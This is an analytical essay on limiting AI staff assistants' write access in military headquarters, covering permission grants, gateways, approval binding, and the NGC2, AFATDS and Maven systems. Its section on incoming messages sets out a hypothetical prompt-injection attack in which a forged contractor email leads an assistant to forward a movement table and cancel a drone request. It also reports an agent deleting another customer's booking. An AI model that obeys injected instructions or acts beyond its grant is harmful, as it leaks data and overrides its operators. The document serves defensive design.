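Suppose the brigade wants the assistant to send the hourly fuel report without asking anyone. The administrator could build the grant in eight steps:

1. Account: the logistics assistant's own, acting for the logistics officer.
2. Operation: create and send a message. The account cannot edit, forward or delete one.
3. Record type: the fuel report form and no other.
4. Fields: the unit, the litres on hand and the time of the count. The form has no box for free text.
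5. Recipients: the support battalion and the division's logistics section.
6. Quantity and rate: no figure above the unit's storage capacity, and one report per unit per hour.
7. Expiry: 0600, when the night shift ends.
8. Log: every call, whether the software permits or refuses it.

The second step alone would be too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) illustrates this with a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount: once an agent may use the tool, it may pay anyone. The paper therefore writes each grant as

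γ = (tool, op, ef, r, E, κ, {pᵢ ↦ βᵢ})

where op and ef are the operation and its effect, r records whether the grant is reusable, E lists the evidence a call must match, κ is the maximum number of calls, and βᵢ is a rule for each parameter pᵢ. A rule may fix the value before the work starts, require the agent to take it from a named field of an earlier search result, or leave the agent free to choose. In the fuel report, the recipients would be fixed and the litres would have to come from the fuel database, so the assistant could not make up a figure.

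The lack of a free-text box matters even though the recipients are fixed. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores content and quantity cannot stop leaks to a recipient who is both permitted and visible to outsiders. If the fuel report also went to a civilian haulage contractor and had a box for remarks, the assistant could write the tank battalion's next position there without breaking any rule about recipients.

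An expiry time is especially useful under jamming because it takes effect without contact, whereas to revoke a grant somebody has to reach the system that enforces it. The drawback is that if the relief shift is late and nobody renews the grant, the reports stop at 0600.

The log needs protection from the assistant. The allied guidance recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate computer, links log entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Each entry depends on the fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) would also deposit fingerprints outside the organisation, and would record approvals as well as tool calls so that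 investigators can spot an action that differs from the one somebody approved. Both methods reveal later tampering, but they don't show that an entry was true when the software first wrote it.

Writing such grants for all of a staff's work would be difficult. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares agents with phone apps and points out that a language model can compute many different kinds of functions, so a developer cannot easily list what it needs, and that agents typically get the same access to every tool whatever the task. Headquarters have some advantage, because much of their traffic already uses fixed forms and commanders already delegate particular decisions to particular officers. But the fuel report is an easy case. A FRAGORD often has to explain a changed situation in free text, which is a good reason to keep it at the staging tier.

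### Where the check runs

These limits have to be enforced somewhere the model cannot influence. If they were only written in its instructions, a good model would usually follow them. But the model receives its instructions as text, along with the messages and reports it reads, and something in those messages may lead it to disregard the limits.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) requires that people write the authorization rules and that no part of a rule come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise a misleading document that changes the account number in a proposed payment could also change the list of permitted accounts. The paper also distinguishes choosing an agent's tools at the start from checking each call as the agent makes it. An example in the allied guidance shows why each call needs checking. An intruder takes over one component of a customer-support agent,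 but the agent still relies on the permissions it received at start-up, so it makes account changes that should have needed a fresh check.

The check can run in the receiving system or in a gateway, a separate program through which every call must pass. The receiving system has the best access to its own records and can check, for instance, whether an order is already in force. But a brigade uses software from many vendors, and some of that software may be unable to check individual fields. A gateway can apply the same rules to all of it. Like Oktenli's external check, a gateway works regardless of what the model has concluded.

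To stop the assistant from bypassing the gateway, *aiAuthZ* runs it on a computer for which the assistant has no credentials. The gateway's broker holds the passwords to other systems, and the assistant can only refer to them by name. Each user message is signed, so the authority for a call comes from the latest verified human message and never from text that the model has read.

When a call exceeds the grant, the gateway can refuse it or hold it for a person to approve. Someone has to choose between these beforehand for each kind of call. The allied guidance leaves it to designers and operators, explicitly not the agent, to decide when to require approval.

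### Incoming messages that misdirect the assistant

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for a language model in text that the model will read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human user. It notes that an email inbox is both something the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile instructions. The same is true of a headquarters inbox, which receives messages from allies, contractors and units whose equipment the enemy may have captured.

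Suppose the enemy controls a haulage contractor's email account and uses it to send the headquarters a delivery notice. The notice contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward tonight's movement table to a certain address and cancel the drone watching Route Cedar. When the operations officer asks the assistant to summarise unread messages, it treats the instruction as part of its task and writes calls to forward the table and cancel the drone request. If the assistant has the officer's full rights, both calls succeed, and the officer sees only the summary.

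With scoped write access, the gateway does not forward the table, because the account has no forwarding operation and the address is not on its list. The assistant can at most stage the cancellation of the drone request for an officer to approve. The officer should be suspicious of a cancellation that nobody asked for, but might approve it anyway on a busy night.

The headquarters could also divide the work. The allied guidance suggests separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so the component that reads outside messages would have no tools for writing. It could pass on the delivery time and the number of trucks in fixed fields, which would leave out the hidden line. This does not protect against false information, such as a forged report that mines have closed Route Cedar. The report contains no instruction to the model, and no permission check would reject it. Staffs have always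 had to judge such reports, but an assistant that summarises them may remove clues to their origin.

### Tying an approval to its content

At the staging tier, the software must also ensure that the order it releases is the one the officer approved. European payment rules already require something similar. The code that authorises an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either cancels the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends the rule to everything an AI agent does.

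Under their design, the gateway would arrange the staged convoy order's fields in a standard sequence, so that identical orders always produce identical data, and compute a hash of the result. It would create the approval card from the same data. When the operations officer approves, a device under the officer's control signs the hash. The gateway then carries out the stored order once, and only before the approval expires. If someone changes the departure time from 2000 to 2010 after the signature, the new version has a different hash and needs a new approval.

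The system has to compare the outgoing order with the approved version at the moment of release. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with agents that use web browsers, where a hostile page could replace the payee just after the user clicks "approve". Its software records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and stops and asks the user again if they differ. Checking those two fields is enough for a payment, but an order would need every field checked. *ZeroGate* (2026) also protects against reuse of an approval. Its signed approval covers one exact action, and repeating the request only returns the original approval.

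Even the full text may not be enough, because the half-page FRAGORD refers to a map overlay that shows Route Cedar. If somebody redraws the overlay after approval, the order's wording stays the same but the trucks take a different route. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) solves the equivalent problem in software engineering by binding approval to the contents of the files that a deployment will read. An order system could do the same for annexes and overlays.

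Many agent products don't bind an approval to the specific action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten programs for running agents and could measure this binding in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after approval.

Approval also depended on who wrote the card. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to an attacker's address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All fifteen approved the email when the agent wrote the card and left out the blind copy, but all fifteen refused when trusted code generated the card from the actual email. Across all the tests, the trusted card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. No people took part, so the tests did not measure how an officer would perform.

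A trusted card would show the recipient added in the email attack, but it would not reveal that the assistant had left out the cavalry squadron in the convoy case. To catch that omission, the card would also have to list the units along the route that the order does not reach.

Strict binding also requires more approvals, because even a ten-minute change needs a new one. Kodathala and colleagues allow an approver to leave named fields open within limits. The operations officer could give a single-use approval for any departure between 2000 and 2015, with everything else fixed. This is a small standing approval that the officer has knowingly signed. Their design also limits how many requests an agent may submit, although repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

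### Three headquarters systems

The table applies these methods to the brigade. The entries are illustrative, and another headquarters might reasonably set them differently.

| System | The assistant may write | The assistant may only stage | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan database | Fuel and ammunition totals in the working copy, taken from unit reports | Changes to a route, timing, task or boundary in a plan already in force | Editing target lists; approving or deleting a version of the plan |
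| Sensor-request queue | New requests from its own section, at routine priority, up to three an hour | A new time, higher priority or cancellation for its own section's requests | Changing or removing another unit's request; assigning a drone |
| Message system | The hourly fuel report, on its fixed form, to two named recipients | FRAGORDs, requests to other units and anything with free text | Adding recipients outside the brigade; acknowledging orders |

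The plan database, which looks like the safest of the three because editing a plan does not send anything, is becoming riskier as vendors connect plans to the systems that carry them out. According to *Foundation for Modern Mission Command*, by the planning-software company Onebrief, fires plans will move directly into fires systems and supply tasks will synchronise with logistics systems. With such links, as with Maven's link to the artillery system, data entered in one program can set off work in another. Whoever writes the grant therefore needs to know which fields feed other systems and to review the grant whenever a vendor adds a connection.

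The bar on altering other units' sensor requests guards against a kind of error that has already occurred in civilian use, without any attacker involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that, while booking gym classes for its user, reserved them further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A brigade assistant that has to get a drone over Route Cedar might similarly delete the request of a company that is about to attack. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to keep a human reviewing and approving what agents do. In a shared queue, a bar in the software is more reliable, because the officer who approves the change may not know why the other unit needs the drone.

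The assistant is not allowed to acknowledge orders, because an acknowledgement is supposed to show that a person at the receiving unit has the order. If each unit's assistant acknowledged automatically, the sender would get replies from every unit at once, perhaps before anyone had read the order.

Each entry in the table governs a single write, so Oktenli's warning about accumulation still applies. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

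### The Next Generation Command and Control prototype

These limits work only if the underlying system can control access and keep a log. An early version of the U.S. Army's newest headquarters software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), could do neither reliably. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the auditors of the U.S. Congress, describes NGC2 as four layers: applications, shared data, computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that carry information. Write access is especially important in the shared data layer because one wrong entry may appear in several applications. The Army tentatively plans to equip eleven divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032.

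On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need, and no log tracked what users did. The Army could not verify that the software was secure. Some third-party applications had not gone through Army security assessments. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a passage in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without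 proper oversight.

At the end of the same month, Anduril, the company leading the project, reported that soldiers had already fired 26 live howitzer missions with the prototype during an NGC2 exercise in Colorado.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Its partner, Palantir, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, as saying that the Army had helped the developers sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and "put mitigations in place". This claims less than the headline's "Resolves", since a mitigation may reduce a risk without removing its cause. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a weak source because it is an automated news summary, reports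 Garciga as also saying that the Army resolved most problems within days or weeks, with one application still needing work. These replies show that the Army acted on the memo, but not how NGC2 now separates users' access or what it logs.

By June 2026 the Army had chosen a common data layer, with Anduril in charge and Palantir still a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). That summer the 4th Infantry Division spent a week using NGC2 in a simulated battle in California. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Security teams now scan each application before it joins and while it is in use. During recent testing, the monitoring tools automatically isolated one that behaved strangely. After complaints about typing long passwords in combat gloves, vendors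 redesigned the software so that soldiers log in only once.

The memo concerned human users and software in general, not AI assistants, but its findings would still have undermined every tier above. An assistant working through a soldier's account would have inherited access to everything. The rule that the user's rights and the assistant's grant must both cover a call would have given little protection, because the user's rights had no effective limits. Without a log, nobody could have shown whether a person or an assistant had changed an order, or gathered the evidence needed to decide whether to promote an assistant to a higher tier. A flaw in an unchecked application might also have provided a way around the gateway.

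The later improvements of scanning and automatic isolation are good defences against faulty or hostile applications, but an assistant misled by a forged message may behave normally and stage a plausible order in the correct format. The single login is sensible for a soldier in a moving vehicle, but if an assistant works in the same session, the software needs some other way to distinguish the assistant's calls from the soldier's taps on the screen.

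## AFATDS: rules that stop some fire missions for an operator

U.S. artillery staffs have used adjustable approval gates since the 1990s. Their software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), takes in target reports, recommends a weapon for each target and sends the mission to a unit that can fire. According to AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, the 1st Cavalry Division in Texas received it first, in 1996. The Army has revised the software many times since, and *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) reports a further upgrade to the 30-year-old program.

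AFATDS as described here applies rules that people have written down, rather than using a language model. A manager at its developer, Raytheon, calls it a "rules-based expert system". Staff officers choose which missions it sends on by itself and which it holds for a person, so the same program can be at the sending tier for one kind of mission and at the staging tier for another. A fire mission is much narrower than an operation order, since most of it fits into fixed fields such as target type, location and ammunition. The experience with AFATDS therefore applies best to the parts of a staff assistant's work that also use fixed forms.

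### One mission in 1995

*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) followed a typical mission through the software just after its first operational test. The mission begins in the corps headquarters cell that coordinates attacks deep behind the enemy's front line.

1. An intelligence sensor detects an enemy surface-to-surface missile, and the report reaches the cell's AFATDS as a digital message.
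2. The software finds this kind of missile on the high-payoff target list, which names the targets whose loss would most help the commander's plan. It then pairs the target with a weapon.
3. It checks the mission against the restrictions on its map. The flight path crosses an air corridor, which the Army's liaison team at the air operations centre entered earlier.
4. An amber warning appears in the operator's "intervention window". The operator presses "OK", and the software sends a request to the liaison team.
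5. The target appears on the team's screen with a handshake icon. The operator there clicks on it and approves or denies the mission.
6. If the answer is yes, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

Two people handle the mission, but the first "OK" only allows the question to be sent. Hughes considered that step unnecessary. In his view, the best version of the system would have no operator intervene at the corps cell, and he wrote that AFATDS "was planned to operate" this way. The liaison team could still refuse the mission, but its job is to keep missiles away from aircraft, and it is not well placed to judge whether the sensor had really detected a missile. If a mission crossed no corridor, presumably nobody at corps headquarters would look at it before it reached the firing unit.

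### What makes a mission stop

Colonel Odierno and Major Swingle of the 1st Cavalry Division explained the settings in *Field Artillery* (1996), the Army's artillery bulletin. Fire support officers, who advise commanders on artillery and air attacks, set "intervention points" in the software. An intervention point can stop a mission based on its type, its value, the target's description, the part of the battlefield, the recommended weapon, the requesting unit's priority, an earlier denial, or any combination of these. The officer can then let the mission continue, deny it, assign it to another weapon such as an aircraft, or ask a higher headquarters for more fire.

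The mission's value is a score based on the commander's guidance. Moran and Swayne of the 4th Infantry Division explained in *Field Artillery* (2001) that AFATDS combines weighted entries for the type of target, the area it is in, the unit that asked for fire and whether the target was already on a prepared list. In *U.S. Marine Specific Software Interoperability Requirements of the AFATDS and IOS Software*, Thome (2002) gives the example of guidance to fire on enemy command posts as soon as somebody identifies them but to leave supply sites alone. An operator enters the guidance as rules, which the software stores in tables.

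With these settings, Odierno and Swingle explained, officers could let high-priority missions go straight to the artillery's fire direction centre and stop lower-priority ones for review. Most published proposals for AI agents do nearly the reverse, requiring more human approval as the consequences grow. The difference makes sense because these intervention points are mainly for rationing guns and ammunition. A commander who has already made enemy rocket launchers the top priority gains little from reviewing that ranking again, but a minor target may not be worth the shells.

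Safety depends more on a separate check, the clearance of fires. AFATDS compares the target's location, plus a margin, with the restrictions on the map. If the target area conflicts with a restriction, AFATDS sends a clearance request to whoever set it and holds the mission until every affected headquarters has cleared it. The software identifies the recipients from the map, so operators don't have to remember them. In the convoy case, a similar rule would have held the order until the cavalry squadron answered.

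Such a check depends on the map being right. Odierno and Swingle warned officers against clearing missions from the AFATDS display alone, because units without the system reported their positions less promptly. They told staffs to keep checking with the commanders on the ground.

The division also kept one important approval outside the software. In a simulated campaign that LaPorte and Odierno describe in the same issue, the division could turn nearly all its artillery on a single enemy formation. This disrupted other fire plans, so a brigade commander had to request it by radio, and only the commanding general or one deputy could approve it. The division did this 13 times. A headquarters could handle an assistant's most disruptive requests the same way.

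### Counterfire without an operator

By 2001 the 4th Infantry Division had removed the operator from one class of mission. Its radars tracked incoming shells and calculated the positions of the enemy guns. In the method Moran and Swayne describe, AFATDS checked each position against the map restrictions and the commander's guidance. If the weapon was on the high-payoff list, the software sent the mission to a firing unit "without user intervention". Moran tested the method in a large exercise in California that April.

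The division had made the decisions beforehand, in a table attached to its operation plan. Air defence had a weight of 100, artillery 96 and engineer equipment 86. For nine of the ten entries under artillery, a report qualified only if it was at most 15 minutes old and located the target to within 50 metres. Artillery may normally fire beyond the coordinated fire line without asking the ground commander again. The zone for automatic missions began three kilometres past that line, which left a margin around the rocket launchers' two-kilometre danger area.

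This was a standing approval with limits on the record types, the area, the required accuracy and the age of the data. AFATDS could also drop a mission that had waited longer than the time limit set for its type of target.

The rules could not correct a bad input. The radar had an optional setting that averaged all detections within a 238-metre radius into one location, to avoid overloading its memory. Moran and Swayne warn that this could place a target more than 200 metres from the real gun. A 50-metre standard helps only if the report states its true error.

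In another article in the 1996 bulletin, Ellis and McCormick announced a broader kind of standing approval, the "trigger event". An operator would describe an event in advance, such as enemy scouts appearing on a certain approach, and AFATDS would respond automatically when a report matched. It might start a fire plan, task a sensor or send movement orders. The last two are ordinary staff products, so the planners of an artillery program had considered sending such orders automatically, under set rules, some thirty years ago. Thome listed trigger criteria among the system's requirements in 2002 but did not say how often units used them.

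An enemy who can guess such rules may exploit them. *The Red Ruse* (Chapman, 2021) describes Russian and Chinese decoys that imitate the weapons on American high-payoff lists, some with hot water pumped through them to create a heat signature. They are meant to make artillery fire early and reveal its position. An inflatable launcher would not fool a radar that tracks real shells, but it might set off a rule based on sightings. Before removing a stop, a headquarters should ask how easily an enemy could produce the report that triggers the action.

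### Did units remove stops for speed?

The 4th Infantry Division wanted fewer human steps. Moran and Swayne list automating as many decisions as possible among their aims, and say the method saved time and freed targeting officers for other work. Their article shows that a division chose automatic processing, but it does not report how long missions took before and after the change, so readers cannot tell how much time the division saved.

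In the same issue, Major General Toney Stricklin, who ran the Army's artillery school, also complained about the delays. Each call for fire passed through company, battalion-level and brigade cells in turn, he wrote, when in theory it should have travelled at the speed of electricity. He proposed sending the call to the firing unit first and letting AFATDS seek clearance while it calculated how to fire, so that checks would run in parallel rather than one after another. A staff assistant could likewise send a convoy order to the operations officer and the cavalry squadron at the same time, and release it only after both had agreed.

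The Marines were more cautious. Thome reports that they kept a "man in the loop" for the clearance step, although AFATDS could perform it automatically. In automatic mode the software usually took between a few milliseconds and a second to process a mission. Staffs above division level worried that AFATDS data did not match their other systems, and Thome expected any such doubt to push them back to manual processing, even though it was slower.

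No published test appears to have timed the same missions with and without intervention points. The 1st Cavalry Division's simulated campaign offers only a rough comparison. A special operations team reported a large group of rocket launchers, and the report reached the division's intelligence cell in three minutes. The launchers were out of range, so the division asked corps to use long-range missiles. The division moved a rocket unit closer while it waited for approval and clear airspace, and the missiles flew within 20 minutes. That figure covers the whole process, so nobody can tell from it how long approval took.

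Later accounts from training centres suggest that approval stops were often not the main cause of delay. Nemec and Caldwell, writing in the same issue as Chapman, review exercises at the National Training Center in California in fiscal year 2020. A digital call for fire could pass through the intervention points almost instantly, but soldiers reverted to voice radio, especially when time was short. Nemec and Caldwell blame unreliable connections, poor maintenance and too little practice. Requests made by voice may still go through the checks. In the Marine procedure Thome describes, an operator types the spoken request into AFATDS, which processes it as usual.

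*Killing the Kill Chain*, by Gracey, Higgins and Limpert, reports similar problems at the Army's training centre in Germany. Units left sensors or supporting units out of the database, so some headquarters never received the missions. Rehearsals skipped important links, and staffs lost track of ammunition. Removing an approval gate would not have solved these problems.

Published accounts of wartime use give even less detail about the settings. U.S. and coalition forces used AFATDS in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and users made 107 comments and recommendations based on that experience. The changes that AFCEA describes concern radio links, graphics, the user interface and tracking friendly units, not intervention points. The published accounts do not establish whether units switched off stops in combat. The U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander*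 describes a later version that still has intervention points, which users can set from a web browser.

### Written rules and a model's judgement

Before a battle, an officer can see from the 4th Infantry Division's table that a 20-minute-old report of an enemy howitzer will probably fail the standard. The staff can rehearse that case and expect the same result the next day if the data and settings don't change. If the software fires at the wrong kind of target, investigators can look for the entry responsible and correct it everywhere.

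A language model has no such table. Its output depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read from them which reports it will mark as urgent. The staff can usefully test it on 500 past reports, but a phrase in the next report may change the answer. If asked for its reasons, the model generates an explanation that may not describe what determined its answer.

However, written rules can be hard to understand. Thome describes an AFATDS manual of nearly 1,000 pages in four volumes. Odierno and Swingle stress that officers must learn how the software defines each map restriction, because automatic clearance depends on it. Rules also use only the information entered in their fields. If a message mentions in passing that a friendly patrol has moved into the target area, a language model might detect this, but somebody would have to enter the patrol's position for AFATDS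 to account for it.

Letting a model read the messages while written rules decide what happens next is a workable compromise only if the rules do not depend on the model's guesses. Suppose a scout sees a lorry carrying pipes and reports "a long truck with tubes", and an assistant enters it as a rocket launcher. Every later rule could work correctly and still send the mission to the guns. The problem matters more as newer software, such as the Pentagon's Maven system, connects to AFATDS. A headquarters could reduce the risk by recording where each field came from and stopping any mission whose target type or location was supplied by a language model.

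## Maven Smart System: orders sent by software after approval

AFATDS starts work when a target report arrives, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, covers the steps before that. Maven gathers sensor data, marks possible targets and helps staff choose a weapon for each one. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that once a person approves, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery, and can do so through a direct connection to AFATDS. Maven is therefore the clearest fielded example of the staging tier.

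Maven is more like an AI staff assistant in its permissions than in its technology. Image-recognition models and ordinary workflow software handle most of the steps that lead to a fire order, which has fixed fields. The case is therefore good evidence of how requiring approval changes a staff's work, but weaker evidence of whether officers would catch a language model's mistakes in a page of free text.

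### From a yellow box to a fire order

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* summarises, one user goes from detection to strike without leaving the program:

1. An image-recognition model finds an object in satellite or drone imagery and draws a yellow box around it.
2. A person checks the label.
3. The user selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
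4. The user orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result through the same program.

In a headquarters, more people take part. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), an earlier CSET study, describes a version in which analysts review the marked images, decision-makers choose targets and the chain of command approves each request to strike. The Kentucky National Guard gives a similar account of its 138th Field Artillery Brigade. An analyst filters the data, the operations staff check the result against the commander's objective, and the confirmed information can then pass to AFATDS to generate fire missions.

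Before Maven, staffs copied much of this information from one program to another. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a talk quoted by CSIS that the work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Each copy could introduce an error. Typing a target's easting as 21345 instead of 12345, for example, would move the aim point nine kilometres. The same problem occurs outside targeting. The U.S. Army describes helicopter staff in Iraq who had been copying planned flight routes by hand and were developing a way to import the files into Maven.

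The direct connection removes such errors and is fast. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, passing a target digitally took 743 minutes in an early exercise, in which a Marine missile system struck an inflatable tank. It later took under a minute, though that figure covers only the data transfer, not the time a person needs to judge whether the object is a tank.

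But someone typing the coordinates into AFATDS might also have noticed that they lay in a village, or that the same building had come up the day before. With Maven, people still check the label, pick the weapon and approve, but nobody has to retype the order, so an error that gets past approval reaches AFATDS in a correctly formatted order.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's version, is that 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

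The comparison comes from Probasco's 2024 study of how the corps and its contractors developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reported that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which is widely considered the most efficient in U.S. military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS links the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so even its date is uncertain.

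The two numbers may not be directly comparable. The 20 are the people in the cell, but the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the 2003 cell from elsewhere. The 20 also exclude the people who worked on the software. At least 21 companies contributed to Maven, and some sent engineers who worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

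Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has given a much smaller ratio. He said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist. Both ratios could be right, because he was describing the planning of a whole operation rather than one targeting cell. Tech Brew applied the figures of 20 and 2,000 to the war in Iran, but they come from exercises.

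None of this measures how well officers review proposals. Probasco does not define "performance", and she considered details of how the corps uses Maven unsuitable for publication. Her study does not report how often targets were mistaken, how many proposals officers rejected or how long they spent on each decision. A cell of 20 could match the larger cell's output by using better tools to check equally well, or by checking less.

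Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, a cell of 20 people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to look at every target. Thirty-six seconds may be enough to dismiss a bush that the software has marked as a vehicle, but it is very little time to assess a building in a town.

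One encouraging observation in the study is that soldiers noticed when the image-recognition models became less accurate and switched them off. So at least some users were comparing the yellow boxes with the pictures. They had engineers nearby and were taking part in exercises that were also tests, which probably made faults easier to notice and act on.

### Operation Epic Fury

The U.S. military used Maven on a far larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its name for the war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

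Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he said that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both can be true if the seconds refer to single steps, such as finding a target in the data or matching it with a weapon, and the hours refer to the whole process, but only the hours would leave much time for human review.

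Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the region, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. The published figures do not show whether officers had time to decide well. Staffs had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, and several officers can review targets at once, so dividing the hours by the number of strikes does not give the time anyone spent on each target. Stanley's testimony contains no rejection rate, review time or error rate.

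Al-Monitor, citing media reports, writes that the first day's targets included a school in a building that had previously been part of a military complex. Iran said the attack killed 168 children aged seven to twelve. The strike totals do not show whether Maven proposed the building or whether any record of its use was out of date. If a record was out of date, approval alone would not have been enough, because an old entry can look the same on screen as a current one. The approver would also have needed to see the date and source of the information.

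At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, as Harper reports. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, writes that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. With fewer separate systems, headquarters staff have fewer chances to notice when two of them disagree.

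### Language models and agents

Maven also contains language models, which bring it closer to a staff assistant. CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes three tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads, which falls within the read tier. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build language-model functions without writing code.

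An Agent Studio assistant that can edit records is at the staging tier if its tools wait for the user's confirmation, and at the sending tier if they don't. CSIS does not report which setting units use in Maven. A Palantir demonstration from 2023 shows an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield, receiving courses of action and moving part of the plan forward in the same program. CSIS describes that scenario as illustrative, so it shows what the company wanted to build rather than what headquarters now do.

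Most known uses of language models come before the fire order. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Another official told her that they increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If those gains multiply, the staff could receive 50 times as many proposals in the same period, though nothing in the estimate suggests they could review that many.

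In June 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, added agents that work continuously. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War, announces a programme built partly on the Palantir technology behind Maven. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Tucker (2026) notes continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

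The department's announcement could describe agents at the read tier, which only display options, or agents at the staging tier, which attach a completed order to each option.

The model behind these tools can also change while their permissions stay the same. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools at first. After a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, although Fortune (2026) reported that the military was still using its technology in the war with Iran. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline for removing it had slipped, and DefenseScoop later reported a plan to move all classified AI work to other models by October. A new model will make different mistakes. Officers who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may misjudge its successor, and a log of approvals of the old model's output is poor evidence for giving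 the new one a higher tier. A headquarters should repeat its tests after such a change, even though the screen and the approve button look the same.

### An ammunition order that is always ready

Faster targeting uses up shells faster, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to ammunition supply. Today, staffs forecast what the guns will need, collect reports of what each unit has left, write and submit an order, and plan the delivery. They do much of this with spreadsheets, emails and phone calls. The unit reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

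Maven already holds the planned targets and could use them to forecast demand for ammunition. If the Army added live stock levels and the state of its depots and trucks, Maven could keep an order up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. A planning tool like those used by parcel companies would then produce a delivery plan in minutes. The order would be at the staging tier and is much closer to ordinary staff work than a fire mission is.

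The quality of the order would depend on the reports. For example, suppose a battalion expects to fire 600 shells, wants 100 in reserve, has 300 on hand and has another 100 on the way. The software would order

600 + 100 − 300 − 100 = 300 shells.

But if the battalion has fired 150 shells since its last report, it needs 450, and the order for 300 would be wrong even though it was complete and correctly formatted. A supply sergeant who phones the battalion might find the error, but a commander who sees only the finished order would not, unless the order also showed how old each count was.

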